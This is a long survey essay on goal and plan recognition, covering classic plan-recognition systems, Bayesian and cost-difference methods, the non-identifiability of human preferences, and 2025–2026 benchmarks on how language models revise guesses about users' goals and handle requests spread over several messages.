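In the copied-files example, each candidate explanation has its own probability, so plausibility equals probability and the same thresholds apply. On Friday the leading explanation has a probability of 37.5%, so the program would wait. After the laptop order, the backup explanation leads by 81 percentage points, but its probability is 87.9%, just below the 0.9 threshold. Carberry would set the thresholds according to what is at stake, so they would differ between medical advice and travel advice.

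Her system also avoids the common error of inferring a goal just because someone takes a step that is typical of it. Going to the post office is a typical step in registering for the US military draft. If the program already has reason to think someone is registering, the trip supports that belief. But the program should not infer registration from the trip alone, since most people go to the post office for something else. In Bayesian terms, the trip has a high likelihood given registration, and Carberry's rule stops the program from using that likelihood in place of a prior.

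Carberry worried that a system that always waited and never assumed anything would have to ask so many questions that it would seem obtuse. Van Beek and Cohen pointed out in 1991 that a system often needn't decide which plan the user has, because the best reply would be the same for any of them. For example, an assistant asked to find a file quickly can usually find it without knowing why the user wants it.

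Once the program accepts a conclusion, it uses that conclusion as evidence for the next one, as when it infers the BS degree from Al's computer science major. Carberry modelled this on psychological work suggesting that people treat a conclusion as certain once they are confident enough. This is the program's weak point, because errors can build up. If each of three conclusions is 90% probable given the one before, the chance that all three are right is 73%.

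The program can withdraw some of them. Suppose Al asks about the foreign-language requirement, which BS students don't have. The program withdraws the BS and checks whether any alternative is still plausible. The BA is, so the program replaces the BS with the BA and keeps the computer science major. If no alternative had been plausible, it would have withdrawn the major as well. The list also includes an "Others" entry for novel plans and users' misconceptions, but its plausibility in the examples is 0.04 at most. The designers chose that figure themselves, so they can't use it to detect that their list is poor.

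Carberry wanted conclusions that an adviser could explain and defend, even if they were not always the most probable. That makes sense when the user hears the explanation and can correct it, but it helps much less if the assistant writes the conclusion into a user model without telling the user.

### When the first guess is wrong

Eleven years later, Blaylock complained that most plan recognition systems for dialogue had no particular strategy for handling wrong guesses, although wrong guesses were inevitable. Many assumed that every earlier inference was correct, so when something no longer fitted, about all they could do was reinterpret the whole conversation. He exempted Kautz's logic, which can withdraw conclusions, but his criticism covered the system in Carberry's 1990 book, even though her paper of the same year has the retraction rule. BELIEVER also had a revision process, but its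 designers never specified how to choose among the possible revisions.

Blaylock's own program, for emergency dispatchers, adopts the first interpretation that fits and keeps enough information to undo it. In one example, a dispatcher sends an ambulance to collect a patient at a shopping mall and then go to Rochester General Hospital. The program assumes that the patient will get out there. The dispatcher then orders the crew to collect a second patient at Rochester General and drive on to Highland Hospital. The first patient can't get out at Rochester General if the ambulance has left, so the program undoes its latest changes to the first rescue plan until the contradiction disappears. The trip to Rochester General remains part of the second rescue plan.

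This takes much less work than keeping every interpretation open, and is closer to what the volunteers in 1978 did. But it needs a clear contradiction to trigger the revision, and evidence about motives seldom provides one.

### Inferring goals from costs

Writing a library of plans by hand is slow, and people often do things in ways the library doesn't include. *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009) proposed instead using a planner, a program that takes a description of the possible actions and works out how to reach a goal. The recogniser still needs a list of goals, but it can construct the plans itself. This first version kept only the goals for which the observed actions fitted an optimal plan, so a single detour could eliminate the true goal.

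Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), replaced that test with a probability. For each goal G, the planner finds two costs: the cheapest way of reaching G that includes the observed actions O, and the cheapest way that does not. The first minus the second is Δ. They assume that the odds of seeing O rather than not seeing it are exp(−βΔ), where β again expresses how reliably people choose cheaper plans. The two probabilities must add up to 1, which gives

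P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

If the observed actions make no difference to the effort needed to reach a goal, their probability given that goal is 50%. The probability is higher if they save effort and lower if they waste it. Bayes' rule then combines these likelihoods with the priors.

Suppose a user wants to archive a folder but drags it into a shared space by mistake. The assistant considers two goals, archiving the folder and sharing it with a client, and gives them equal priors. Sharing takes three steps through the shared space and five by any other route, so Δ is −2. Archiving takes four steps with the slip and three without it, so Δ is +1.

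| β | Probability of the action if sharing | Probability of the action if archiving | Posterior for sharing, the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 88% | 27% | 77% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 4.7% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.7% | 99% |

Assuming that people are more rational (a higher β) makes the assistant more confident in the wrong goal and the mistake harder to reverse. To bring the two goals level, later evidence has to be about three times as probable under archiving as under sharing at β = 1, and 21 times as probable at β = 3. Lowering β isn't a general solution, because most actions aren't slips and the assistant would learn too little from them.

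The ranking can be misleading even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose someone who can move only up, down, left or right takes one step up. Of three possible destinations, one is straight above and the others are above and to either side. A shortest route to any of the three can start with that step, but only the route to the one straight above has to, so the formula ranks that destination first. Ramírez and Geffner consider this entirely reasonable, because that goal predicts the step better. The ranking would still be wrong for a person heading to one side until the next turn.

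In another example, an agent crosses an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six destinations along a route that is not the shortest to any of them. The 2009 version would have ruled out all six. The probabilistic version rates A, B and C most likely during the first three steps, and C and D after the seventh. It settles on E, the true destination, only after the eleventh step, so an assistant that stopped at the seventh would have chosen the wrong goal.

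The formula also simplifies by considering only the most efficient plan that includes the observed action and the most efficient plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally efficient plans and only one includes the action, the action should have a probability of about 25%, but the formula gives 50%. The formula therefore overstates how well the action fits goals that people could easily have reached in other ways.

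Ramírez and Geffner tested the method on six sets of simulated problems. In one, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of 20 words. With exact costs, the true word was always among the top-ranked ones, but an average of six words tied for first place after the recogniser had seen a tenth of the actions, and about two after it had seen half. With a fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found, the true word was never among the top-ranked ones after a tenth of the actions, and was there only 73% of the time after all the actions. Bad cost estimates can therefore lead to wrong conclusions about what a person wants. The list of possible goals included the true one in every test, so the results don't show what happens when it is missing.

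Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's inverse planning, introduced earlier with the example of the woman who turns and runs, also infers how probable each goal is from how well an action serves it. It scores one action at a time, while Ramírez and Geffner's cost-difference method compares whole plans. Inverse planning requires the value of every action in every situation for every goal, and an unbroken record of what the person has done so far. The cost-difference method works with gaps in the record, but assumes that actions have predictable results and that everyone knows the starting situation.

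Both methods depend on β, which is hard to infer from watching someone. In Baker and colleagues' rule, β multiplies the value of each action, so two people will behave identically if one cares twice as much about the outcome but chooses half as reliably.

### What behaviour cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that the difficulty extends well beyond one number. They describe a person by a reward function, which says how much the person wants each outcome, and a planner, which is the person's whole way of turning those wants into actions, including every bias. An observer sees only the resulting policy, which is what the person does in each situation. Their proof assumes, in the observer's favour, that the observer knows this policy perfectly, so more watching can't help.

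Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because one can choose a planner that ignores the person's wants and always produces the observed behaviour. That is a silly account of a person, but a preference for simple explanations may not exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together. The table applies their argument to the employee with the copied files.

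| Account | What the employee wants | How the employee decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | To finish the work at home | Sensibly, with some biases |
| Indifferent | Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| Perfectly rational | To do exactly what they do at each moment | Always picks the most rewarding action |
| Perfectly perverse | To avoid exactly what they do at each moment | Always picks the least rewarding action |
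| Reversed | Not to finish the work at home | As the ordinary employee would with the opposite wants |

All five accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation. Applying the planner to the reward function in any of them produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent, rational and perverse accounts are close to that minimum because they consist of the policy plus a few lines. The reversed account is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. An observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the employee wants something or wants its opposite.

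The result assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the ordinary account is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the ordinary account is considerably more complex than the silly ones, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is and where it applies. This is a conjecture, supported by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Even without it, the reversed account is enough to prevent simplicity from singling out the ordinary one. Counting running time as well as length doesn't help, since the silly accounts can run about as fast as the policy.

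An assistant that acts on the wrong account could do a lot of harm. If there is no restriction on what the person might want, then for every strategy the assistant could follow, there is some reward function under which that strategy does at least half as badly as the worst possible one. In practice, nobody builds assistants without assumptions, and no sensible designer would take the perverse account seriously. But the proof shows that neither more data nor a better general-purpose learning method will make those assumptions unnecessary.

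### What extra assumptions restore, and at what price

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredient normative assumptions, which are about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random errors, as in the two methods above. This gives definite answers, but it makes repeated mistakes look like preferences. If the user with the folder makes the same slip three times and the assistant treats each as independent evidence, the probability of the wrong goal rises from 77% after one slip to 97% after three, even at β = 1.

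A designer can instead tell the system which mistakes to expect. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as looking only a short way ahead or valuing immediate rewards too highly. This works if the designer has listed the right bias. Otherwise the true explanation is missing again, this time because the designer left out a mistake rather than a goal.

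A system could also learn how people make mistakes from tasks where it already knows what they want. Researchers have tried this, and have also tried assuming that errors are random and then adjusting that assumption to fit systematic ones. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the second approach promising. The first requires assuming that people make the same kinds of mistake in other tasks, but someone who is careless in a practice exercise may be very careful with client files.

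Another proposal treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory. This would narrow down the possible planners, but Armstrong and Mindermann think it would be extremely difficult to carry out. They also object that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

Examining how a decision-maker reaches a choice may help identify their goal when their behaviour does not. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is stronger, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, judging by his confidence. These goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, the code could show whether she estimated her chances from the cards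 or from Bob's manner. But someone reading the code would still have to know that a variable labelled "cards" represents the cards, and nobody can read a human brain that way. Watching Alice play other games would help in practice, but anyone who does so already relies on many assumptions about people.

Asking people for their reasons is easier, and their answers are often the best evidence available. But people tend to overlook their own biases, and the order of the questions can change how they describe their values. In experiments by Slovic and Tversky, some participants changed their view of which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

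People nevertheless explain each other's behaviour all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Language models may pick up many of these assumptions from human writing, which is one reason to test them as goal recognisers. That may be enough for everyday help, because an assistant that shares its user's assumptions will tend to make guesses the user finds natural. But some assumptions vary between people. In 1984, Joan Miller compared American and Indian explanations of the same behaviour and found systematic differences, which she attributed to different cultural ideas of what a person is. An assistant that has learned one culture's explanations could misread a user from another, and observing that user for longer would not be enough to correct it.

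## Experiments with a known answer and growing evidence

Researchers can check a language model's guesses about goals only when they know the true goal. Logs of real people seldom include it, so experimenters build cases where they set the goal themselves. They can give the model evidence a little at a time and see whether its explanation improves. Most evaluations score only the final answer, as Samanta, Magesh and colleagues point out in *BayesBench* (2026). That score doesn't show whether the model weighed the evidence or guessed right at the start.

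### Working out a goal from part of a plan

In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models the kind of problem that Ramírez and Geffner had given to planners. Each problem describes a small artificial world, the actions possible in it, the starting situation and a list of candidate goals, one of which is correct. The model receives some of an agent's actions, in order but with gaps, and has to identify which goal the agent was pursuing.

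The experiments used four worlds. In Blocks World, an agent stacks lettered blocks and has about 20 possible goals. Campus has short plans and only two goals. Driverlog involves drivers, trucks and packages, and has about seven goals. Dock-Worker Robots also has about seven, with long plans that average 52 actions. Each problem showed either a random 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of a plan's actions or the whole plan. There were 429 problems at each partial level and 163 with the whole plan.

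For comparison, the researchers ran a conventional program that relies on landmarks. A landmark is an action that the agent must take at some point to reach a goal, whichever route it chooses. For example, nobody can build a tower with R on O without at some point putting R on O. The program finds landmarks for every goal and scores each goal G by

score(G) = landmarks of G observed so far / all landmarks of G

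If the agent has taken 3 of the 12 landmark actions for one goal and 2 of the 10 for another, the scores are 0.25 and 0.20, and the program names the first goal. The program ignores how common each goal is. It also ignores wasted effort, which the cost-difference formula takes into account.

The language models had to give every goal a score between 0 and 1, with the scores adding up to 1, and then list the goal or goals with the highest score. An answer counted as accurate if the true goal was on that list. The table gives accuracy in per cent across all four worlds and the average number of goals on the list.

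| Recogniser | 10% seen | 30% | 50% | 70% | All seen | Goals listed at 10% | Goals listed with all seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 59.4 | 69.0 | 87.4 | 98.8 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS | 67.3 | 68.5 | 76.7 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 37.1 | 45.5 | 55.0 | 78.5 | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 31.9 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 44.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

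When evidence is scarce, GPT-OSS, a fairly small model that OpenAI released for anyone to run, includes the right goal in its answer much more often than the landmark program. But it also lists almost four times as many goals, and a longer list is more likely to include the right one. Gusmão and colleagues therefore also report precision, which is the credit for a correct answer divided by the number of goals listed. With 10% of the actions visible, GPT-OSS had a precision of 27.6% and the landmark program 39.4%. With the whole plan visible, GPT-OSS was ahead, by 94.2% to 89.1%. GPT-OSS therefore improved with evidence more than its accuracy figures show, because it also listed fewer goals.

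GPT-4o, an older model, was about as accurate at the end as at the start. The researchers think it relied on what it already knew about each world and ignored the evidence. That can't be the full explanation, because general knowledge hardly helps anyone guess which lettered block will end up on top. GPT-4o also shortened its list from 4.1 goals to 1.8. If it had dropped goals at random, its accuracy would have fallen to about 19%, so it must have learned something from the extra actions, though not much. With the dock robots, it was right 25% of the time after seeing the whole plan, about as often as if it had picked 1.9 of the 7.3 goals at random.

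The dip in GPT-5.4's results looks like premature commitment. Between 10% and 30% of the actions, it cut its list from 4.6 goals to 2.0, and the true goal was on the list less often than before. Its precision rose from 14.9% to 22.4% over the same interval, so the evidence helped it choose, but it discarded more candidates than the evidence justified.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that models differ in how well they use evidence. This fits their results much better than the claim in their discussion that none of the models "reliably improve their predictions as additional evidence accumulates". In their table, GPT-OSS improves at every step and ends within two points of the landmark program.

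### An overconfident answer

In one Blocks World problem, GPT-5.4 was given two actions: the agent put block O on block W, then lifted block R off block P. The model wrote in the explanation with its answer that only four candidate goals required O on W. The true goal was one of those four. Two of the four also required R on O, which would make lifting R the obvious next move.

GPT-5.4 then chose a different goal, in which P sits on A and A sits on W, because lifting R leaves nothing on top of P, as that goal requires. But A can't go on W while O is there, so the agent would have to take O off again, a fact that was included in the model's explanation. By the cost-difference formula, this detour wastes four steps, so at β = 1 the probability of these actions under that goal is less than 2%. GPT-5.4 still ranked the goal first, with no ties, because it gave too little weight to the first action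 when it treated the second as evidence for the goal.

The prompt asked for the scores first and the reasoning afterwards, so the explanation may not show how the model chose. Gusmão and colleagues used this order so that the reasoning could not influence the scores. They leave open whether reasoning first would help.

Their figures on output length suggest that it might. GPT-OSS produced an average of between 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. Most of the difference is probably reasoning that GPT-OSS did before it wrote any scores. If so, the experiment partly compares a model that worked through each problem with models that had to answer almost immediately, which makes it less surprising that a small model beat GPT-5.4. Long reasoning isn't enough by itself, however. Qwen 3.5, a small model from Alibaba,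 produced the most tokens and often returned an empty answer.

The prompt also included no warning that some actions might be missing. In one case, GPT-OSS noticed that the listed actions could not follow directly from one another, decided that the evidence was inconsistent, and gave all 21 goals the same score. Qwen 3.5 sometimes declared the sequence impossible and stopped. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake when it saw a complete plan without being told that it was complete. The plan built a tower of three blocks, exactly as one goal required, but GPT-5.4 chose a goal with a taller tower because the work looked unfinished. An assistant reading a user's activity log has the same problem unless it knows what is missing from the log.

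In other ways the test was easier than real life. The agents made no slips, the true goal was always on the list, and the model was told that exactly one goal was correct. The researchers ran each problem only once per model, so small differences between the scores may be due to chance.

### Evidence that arrives in stages

Gusmão and colleagues gave the models different amounts of evidence in separate problems, so no model had to change an answer it had already given. *AbductionBench*, by Salimi and colleagues, includes a task that does require this. The model has to name the group behind a series of cyberattacks without a list of suspects. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns, covering the group's profile, motives, techniques and past incidents. After each turn it names one group, and it can still see all the earlier evidence and its earlier answers.

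Eight models each worked through 50 cases, for a total of 400 episodes. The model named the same group at every turn in 78.5% of them. Only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went the other way. Based on the models' final scores, about 326 episodes began with a wrong answer, so the models corrected a wrong first answer roughly 2% of the time. Between the first and last turns, Gemini-3.8-Flash improved from 40% to 44% and GPT-5.6-Luna from 24% to 30%, while the other six finished with the same score they started with. Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest model, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes but never named the right group.

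Salimi and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that models anchor on their first explanation, but their results have two other possible explanations. First, a model may never have connected the true group with this kind of attack, so it could not switch to that group however much evidence it saw. Second, the evidence came in a fixed order that seems to have put the group's profile near the beginning. If the profile was the most informative part, a sensible reasoner would also change its mind less and less as the turns went on. Giving the same models all the evidence at once would help to separate anchoring from the other two explanations, because a model that only anchors should then do better.

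The set-up may also have made the models look worse than they are. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, except in Gemini, where they could only set it to the minimum. Four of the eight models were very small, and none was a leading lab's strongest. The researchers ran each episode only once. Because such groups have many aliases, they used another model to judge whether an answer named the right group. They spot-checked its judgements but didn't measure its accuracy systematically.

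More reasoning might not have fixed the problem. In other parts of *AbductionBench*, where models saw all the evidence at once, asking for written reasoning raised one small model's score on a logic dataset from 13.3% to 68.0% but lowered another's on a hypothesis-writing dataset from 40.0% to 2.7%. Written reasoning that led to a wrong answer tended to contain more unresolved contradictions, starting from the first steps. GPT-5.4's explanation of the blocks had the same flaw.

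A different kind of test suggests that anchoring varies with the model and the kind of problem, so a result for one may not hold for another. *DERELAB* (2026) measures how often a model keeps its first answer after new information has made a different answer correct. On rules that hold unless there is an exception, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of such cases and GPT-5-mini in 2%. On properties that things inherit from their category, GPT-5.1's rate fell to 5%, while a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, reached 64%. These puzzles state their rules, so they test revision without requiring the model to think of an explanation.

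### Choosing an explanation and producing one

Thinking of an explanation seems to be a large part of the difficulty. On some datasets, *AbductionBench* tests models both on choosing between explanations and on writing their own. In one of these datasets, ART, models are given the beginning and end of a short story and have to explain what happened in between. They were right 84.5% of the time on average when choosing and 38.2% when writing. On e-CARE, a dataset about everyday causes, the average fell from 82.8% to 47.5%.

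Part of the gap, though probably not all of it, comes from how the two tasks were scored. Someone choosing between two explanations will be right half the time by guessing, so a score of 84.5% could mean that the models picked the right one without guessing in about 69% of cases. In the writing task, a judge compared each explanation with a single reference answer, so a good explanation that differed from the reference could fail. The pattern resembles the rubber-band experiment of Willett and colleagues, in which hardly anyone worked out the instruction but most people found it convincing once they heard it.

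The landmark program's test and the attribution task measure different things. Gusmão and colleagues supplied the list of goals, and the best model used growing evidence well. In the attribution task, the models had to supply the candidates themselves, and they hardly improved as the evidence grew. An assistant guessing why a user did something usually has to supply the candidates too.

### When the model can test its guess

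Models look much better at changing their minds in a study of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players see coloured grids, press keys or click, and must work out both the rules and the goal. For *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played 25 of these games, and collected published records of language models playing the same ones.

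The researchers counted a belief about a rule as a wrong conclusion if the player had accepted it, rather than tentatively guessed it, and the game's code showed it was false. In 119 successful runs, the models reached 593 wrong conclusions and later corrected 451 of them, or 76%. People reached only 15 in 144 successful games and corrected 11. The models weren't necessarily wrong more often, because they write down their beliefs explicitly, while people leave much unsaid. When unsure of a game's goal, models named at least one possible goal on 79 of 83 occasions, and people did so on 36 of 57. In one game, a model recorded that it did not know the goal, considered whether it was to line a shape up with a target or fit it into a template, and settled the question by watching how the game responded.

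Unlike in the attribution task, these models could act, and about 42% of their actions served at least partly to gather information. A false belief about a game also tends to cause a visible failure, much as a probe in a faulty circuit can rule out a diagnosis. Another report about a hacking group seldom contradicts a wrong guess so clearly.

But the two studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle whether acting was the cause. Liu and colleagues call their own comparisons descriptive. The models playing the games were much stronger, most ran at high reasoning settings, and they had far more than six turns. The figure of 451 comes only from successful runs, and a player who never corrects an important mistake is unlikely to win. A language model helped label the errors, and the paper reports accuracy checks for other kinds of label but not for this one.

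The successful runs also used a harness, which is software around the model that can store what it has seen, build a working model of the game, or check a proposed rule against earlier moves. This kind of memory may matter as much as acting. GPT-6 Astra could act in both set-ups tested, but it completed 12 of the 25 games in the standard set-up, where it carried only notes forward, and all 25 with an adapter that preserved more of its earlier reasoning. In the standard set-up it later lost 55 of the 221 rules it had got right, compared with 4 of 132 with the adapter, although the adapter's public records show less of what the model believed.

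Other experiments suggest that feedback alone isn't enough. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to a simulated user over several rounds. The user's preferences about price, duration, stops and departure time stayed the same, and after each recommendation the user told the model which flight they preferred. The models often stopped getting better at inferring the preferences after one round, while a program that applied Bayes' rule kept improving.

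In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) gave three versions of a small model the same task and measured how often each version's recommendation matched the Bayesian program's. Picking one of the three flights at random would match 33% of the time.

| Version of the model | Agreement with the Bayesian program |
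|---|---|
| No extra training | Close to chance |
| Trained on the user's true choices | 69% |
| Trained on the Bayesian program's recommendations | 84% |

All three received the same feedback during the task, so the differences come from training. Training on the true choices worked less well than training on the Bayesian program's recommendations, even though the program is sometimes wrong. A likely reason is that the early rounds didn't provide enough evidence to work out the true choice, so a model trained on it learns to be too certain. The program's recommendations reflect only what the evidence supports at that point.

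Models can also fail when they choose the evidence themselves. *AbductionBench* has five tasks, most of them medical, in which the model decides what to ask or inspect. The share of Gemini-3.8-Flash's questions and tests that were relevant to the right answer fell from 52% to 25% over an episode, partly because hard cases last longer. In a task about faults in cloud computing systems, the best model identified the cause only 10% of the time.

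Feedback from acting probably helped in the games, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient across these experiments. GPT-OSS used growing evidence well without acting, and the untrained model in the flight task made no progress despite feedback after every round. A cleaner test would let one copy of a model choose what to investigate and give a second copy the same evidence without that choice. If the first copy corrected more of its mistakes, the difference would be due to choosing the tests.

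An assistant has fewer chances to test its guesses than a player does. A player can reset a game, and the rules stay the same however often the player tests them. A user who receives help based on a wrong guess may ignore the help, which leaves the assistant with no evidence against the guess.

### Do language models really abduce?

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, by Luciano Floridi and three colleagues, gives a reason to expect models to be poor at revising. A language model learns to predict the next token from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of explanations, so it produces text with the form of an explanation. If someone asks why a car won't start on a cold morning, the model may mention a weak battery and thick engine oil, then add that the battery is the most likely cause. On this view, the model has learned to add that last step from how people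 usually finish such answers, and it has not weighed the causes.

Floridi and colleagues accept that models generate candidate explanations, sometimes useful ones. But they think models lack the next step, in which a scientist checks the hypothesis against the world, because a model working alone gets no feedback on whether its explanation is true. They also describe "over-abduction", the habit of offering an explanation when a careful person would say they need more information. In their example, Alice finds Bob unconscious beside a spilt cup of coffee. The model suggests that he slipped or fainted, and favours slipping because that is a familiar story.

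GPT-4o's results and the attribution task fit this account fairly well. GPT-OSS fits less well. Its answers followed the evidence closely in a world of arbitrary letters, and when it had seen little evidence, it left almost five goals tied instead of choosing one. Floridi and colleagues argue generally that a model may succeed at such tasks because it met many similar problems in training. That is possible here, since Blocks World is a textbook example. Gusmão and colleagues suggest repeating their test with disguised names for the objects and actions, a change that made models' performance collapse in earlier work on planning. If GPT-OSS still improved with evidence after this change, familiarity with similar problems would be a much weaker explanation for its success.

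In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the models did check their beliefs and correct them, which bears on the claim about testing. Floridi and colleagues would probably credit the harness, since they say that adding other systems to a model only proves their point. That is fair for the bare model, but people use assistants with memory, search and other tools, so what matters for them is whether the combined system revises its explanations.

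The argument also has a gap, because knowing that a model predicts tokens does not tell us what it computes to predict them, and comparing explanations could be one way of predicting well. But Salimi and colleagues warn in their survey that higher accuracy need not mean that a model is really inferring an explanation.

Examining a model's internal activity is more informative. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained simple decoders to read this activity during the flight task. In the version that had learned from the Bayesian program, the decoders recovered something close to the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the user's possible preferences. When the researchers inserted a different starting belief about the user, the model's recommendations shifted somewhat. These results are evidence that this model, on this task, does more than imitate the wording of explanations. The version without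 extra training showed almost no sign of such probabilities, so the experiment shows what training can add to a small model, but not what a typical assistant already contains.

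## Experiments with simulated conversations

An assistant learns much of what it knows about a person's aims from their messages, which often leave something out. To study how assistants handle incomplete requests, researchers write the full request in advance and have a language model play a user who reveals it bit by bit.

### Splitting a request into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into short pieces. In one maths problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight, then mentions the other facts one at a time. An assistant told only his hourly rate and target will probably answer three hours. If the user then mentions the melting, which removes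 8 snowballs an hour, the assistant has to change its answer to five hours.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one piece of information per message, choosing the one that best fitted the conversation, such as the answer to a question the assistant had just asked. Nobody told the assistant that more was coming. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal.

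The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times on each instruction. Every model did worse on every task when the request came in pieces, scoring 39% lower on average than with the full instruction. GPT-4.1's results on four of the tasks, in per cent, are fairly typical.

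| Task | Full instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Software commands | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

The middle column shows the effect of the rewording alone. Models that received all the pieces in one message kept about 95% of their original score, so the drop comes mostly from spreading the request over several messages. Splitting it over just two messages caused the drop in both models that the researchers tested for this. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

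The models mainly became less reliable rather than less capable. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model with the same instruction might therefore succeed once and fail the next time. This is consistent with the result depending on an early guess, although other chance differences between conversations could have the same effect.

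The user always stated the general aim in the first message, so the test concerns missing details rather than hidden motives. An assistant that gets Jay's problem wrong has been told what the user wants to find out, but has settled too early on what the problem is.

### Does answering early cause the failure?

Laban and colleagues grouped the programming and maths conversations by when the assistant first tried to answer. In the other tasks, models nearly always answered straight away, so the timing varied too little to study.

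| First answer came in | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

For all 15 models, the latest group scored higher than the earliest, so the pattern isn't just a matter of weaker models answering sooner. But it doesn't prove that answering early causes failure, partly because a conversation ends once the assistant answers correctly. If the assistant gives a correct first answer after the second of five planned messages, that turn becomes the last. If the fifths refer to the turns that took place rather than the turns planned, every correct first answer falls in the latest group. Part of the difference between 30.9 and 64.4 would then come from how the researchers sorted the conversations.

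The instructions also differ. Some opening messages look complete enough to answer immediately, and the details that follow may be unusually awkward. The number of pieces may matter too. The first reply in a four-message conversation comes a quarter of the way through, so the earliest group may consist mainly of longer and harder requests.

The scoring, however, favours early answers. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) explain in the conference version of their paper that each conversation receives the score of its best answer. Assistants that started answering early therefore got more attempts, but they still did worse.

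A separate experiment provides better evidence that the earlier conversation lowers scores. When GPT-4o received all the pieces in a single message, it scored 90.9% on the four tasks in the first table. When the user sent the same complete list at the end of a split conversation, it scored 76.6%. The final request was the same, so something in the earlier turns lowered the score by about 14 points. For GPT-4o-mini, the drop was 18 points. The model's own wrong answers are the most likely cause, because correct programs from split conversations were 27% longer than those from full instructions, as if they still contained parts of earlier attempts. But the earlier turns also contain the assistant's explanations and the user's scattered remarks, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the wrong answers.

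*Found in Conversation* (2026) describes a way to train models to wait for the last message when a request is split across several, then answer as they would have answered the full request. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on split requests from 44.7% to 71.7%. The training changed both when the model answered and what it answered, so the result can't show how much of the gain came from waiting. A cleaner test would send two copies of a model the same messages in the same order. One copy would answer immediately, and the other would have to wait.

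### Newer models

These were models from 2025 or earlier. Laban's team later repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The largest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things a user may do during a conversation: add a detail, change one, or move on to a related task. The table gives GPT-5.5's percentage accuracy when the user did each of these twice.

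| During the conversation, the user | Maths | Database queries | Search | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the full request at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Added details | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Changed details | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Moved to another task | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Did all three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Late details hurt performance little except in search, where a model that misunderstands the request early can look for the wrong thing. Each test used 50 to 200 problems, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. Adding details only twice is also easier on the model than revealing every fact in its own message, so these results don't contradict the 33% drop, but they suggest that a strong 2026 model can usually handle a few late details.

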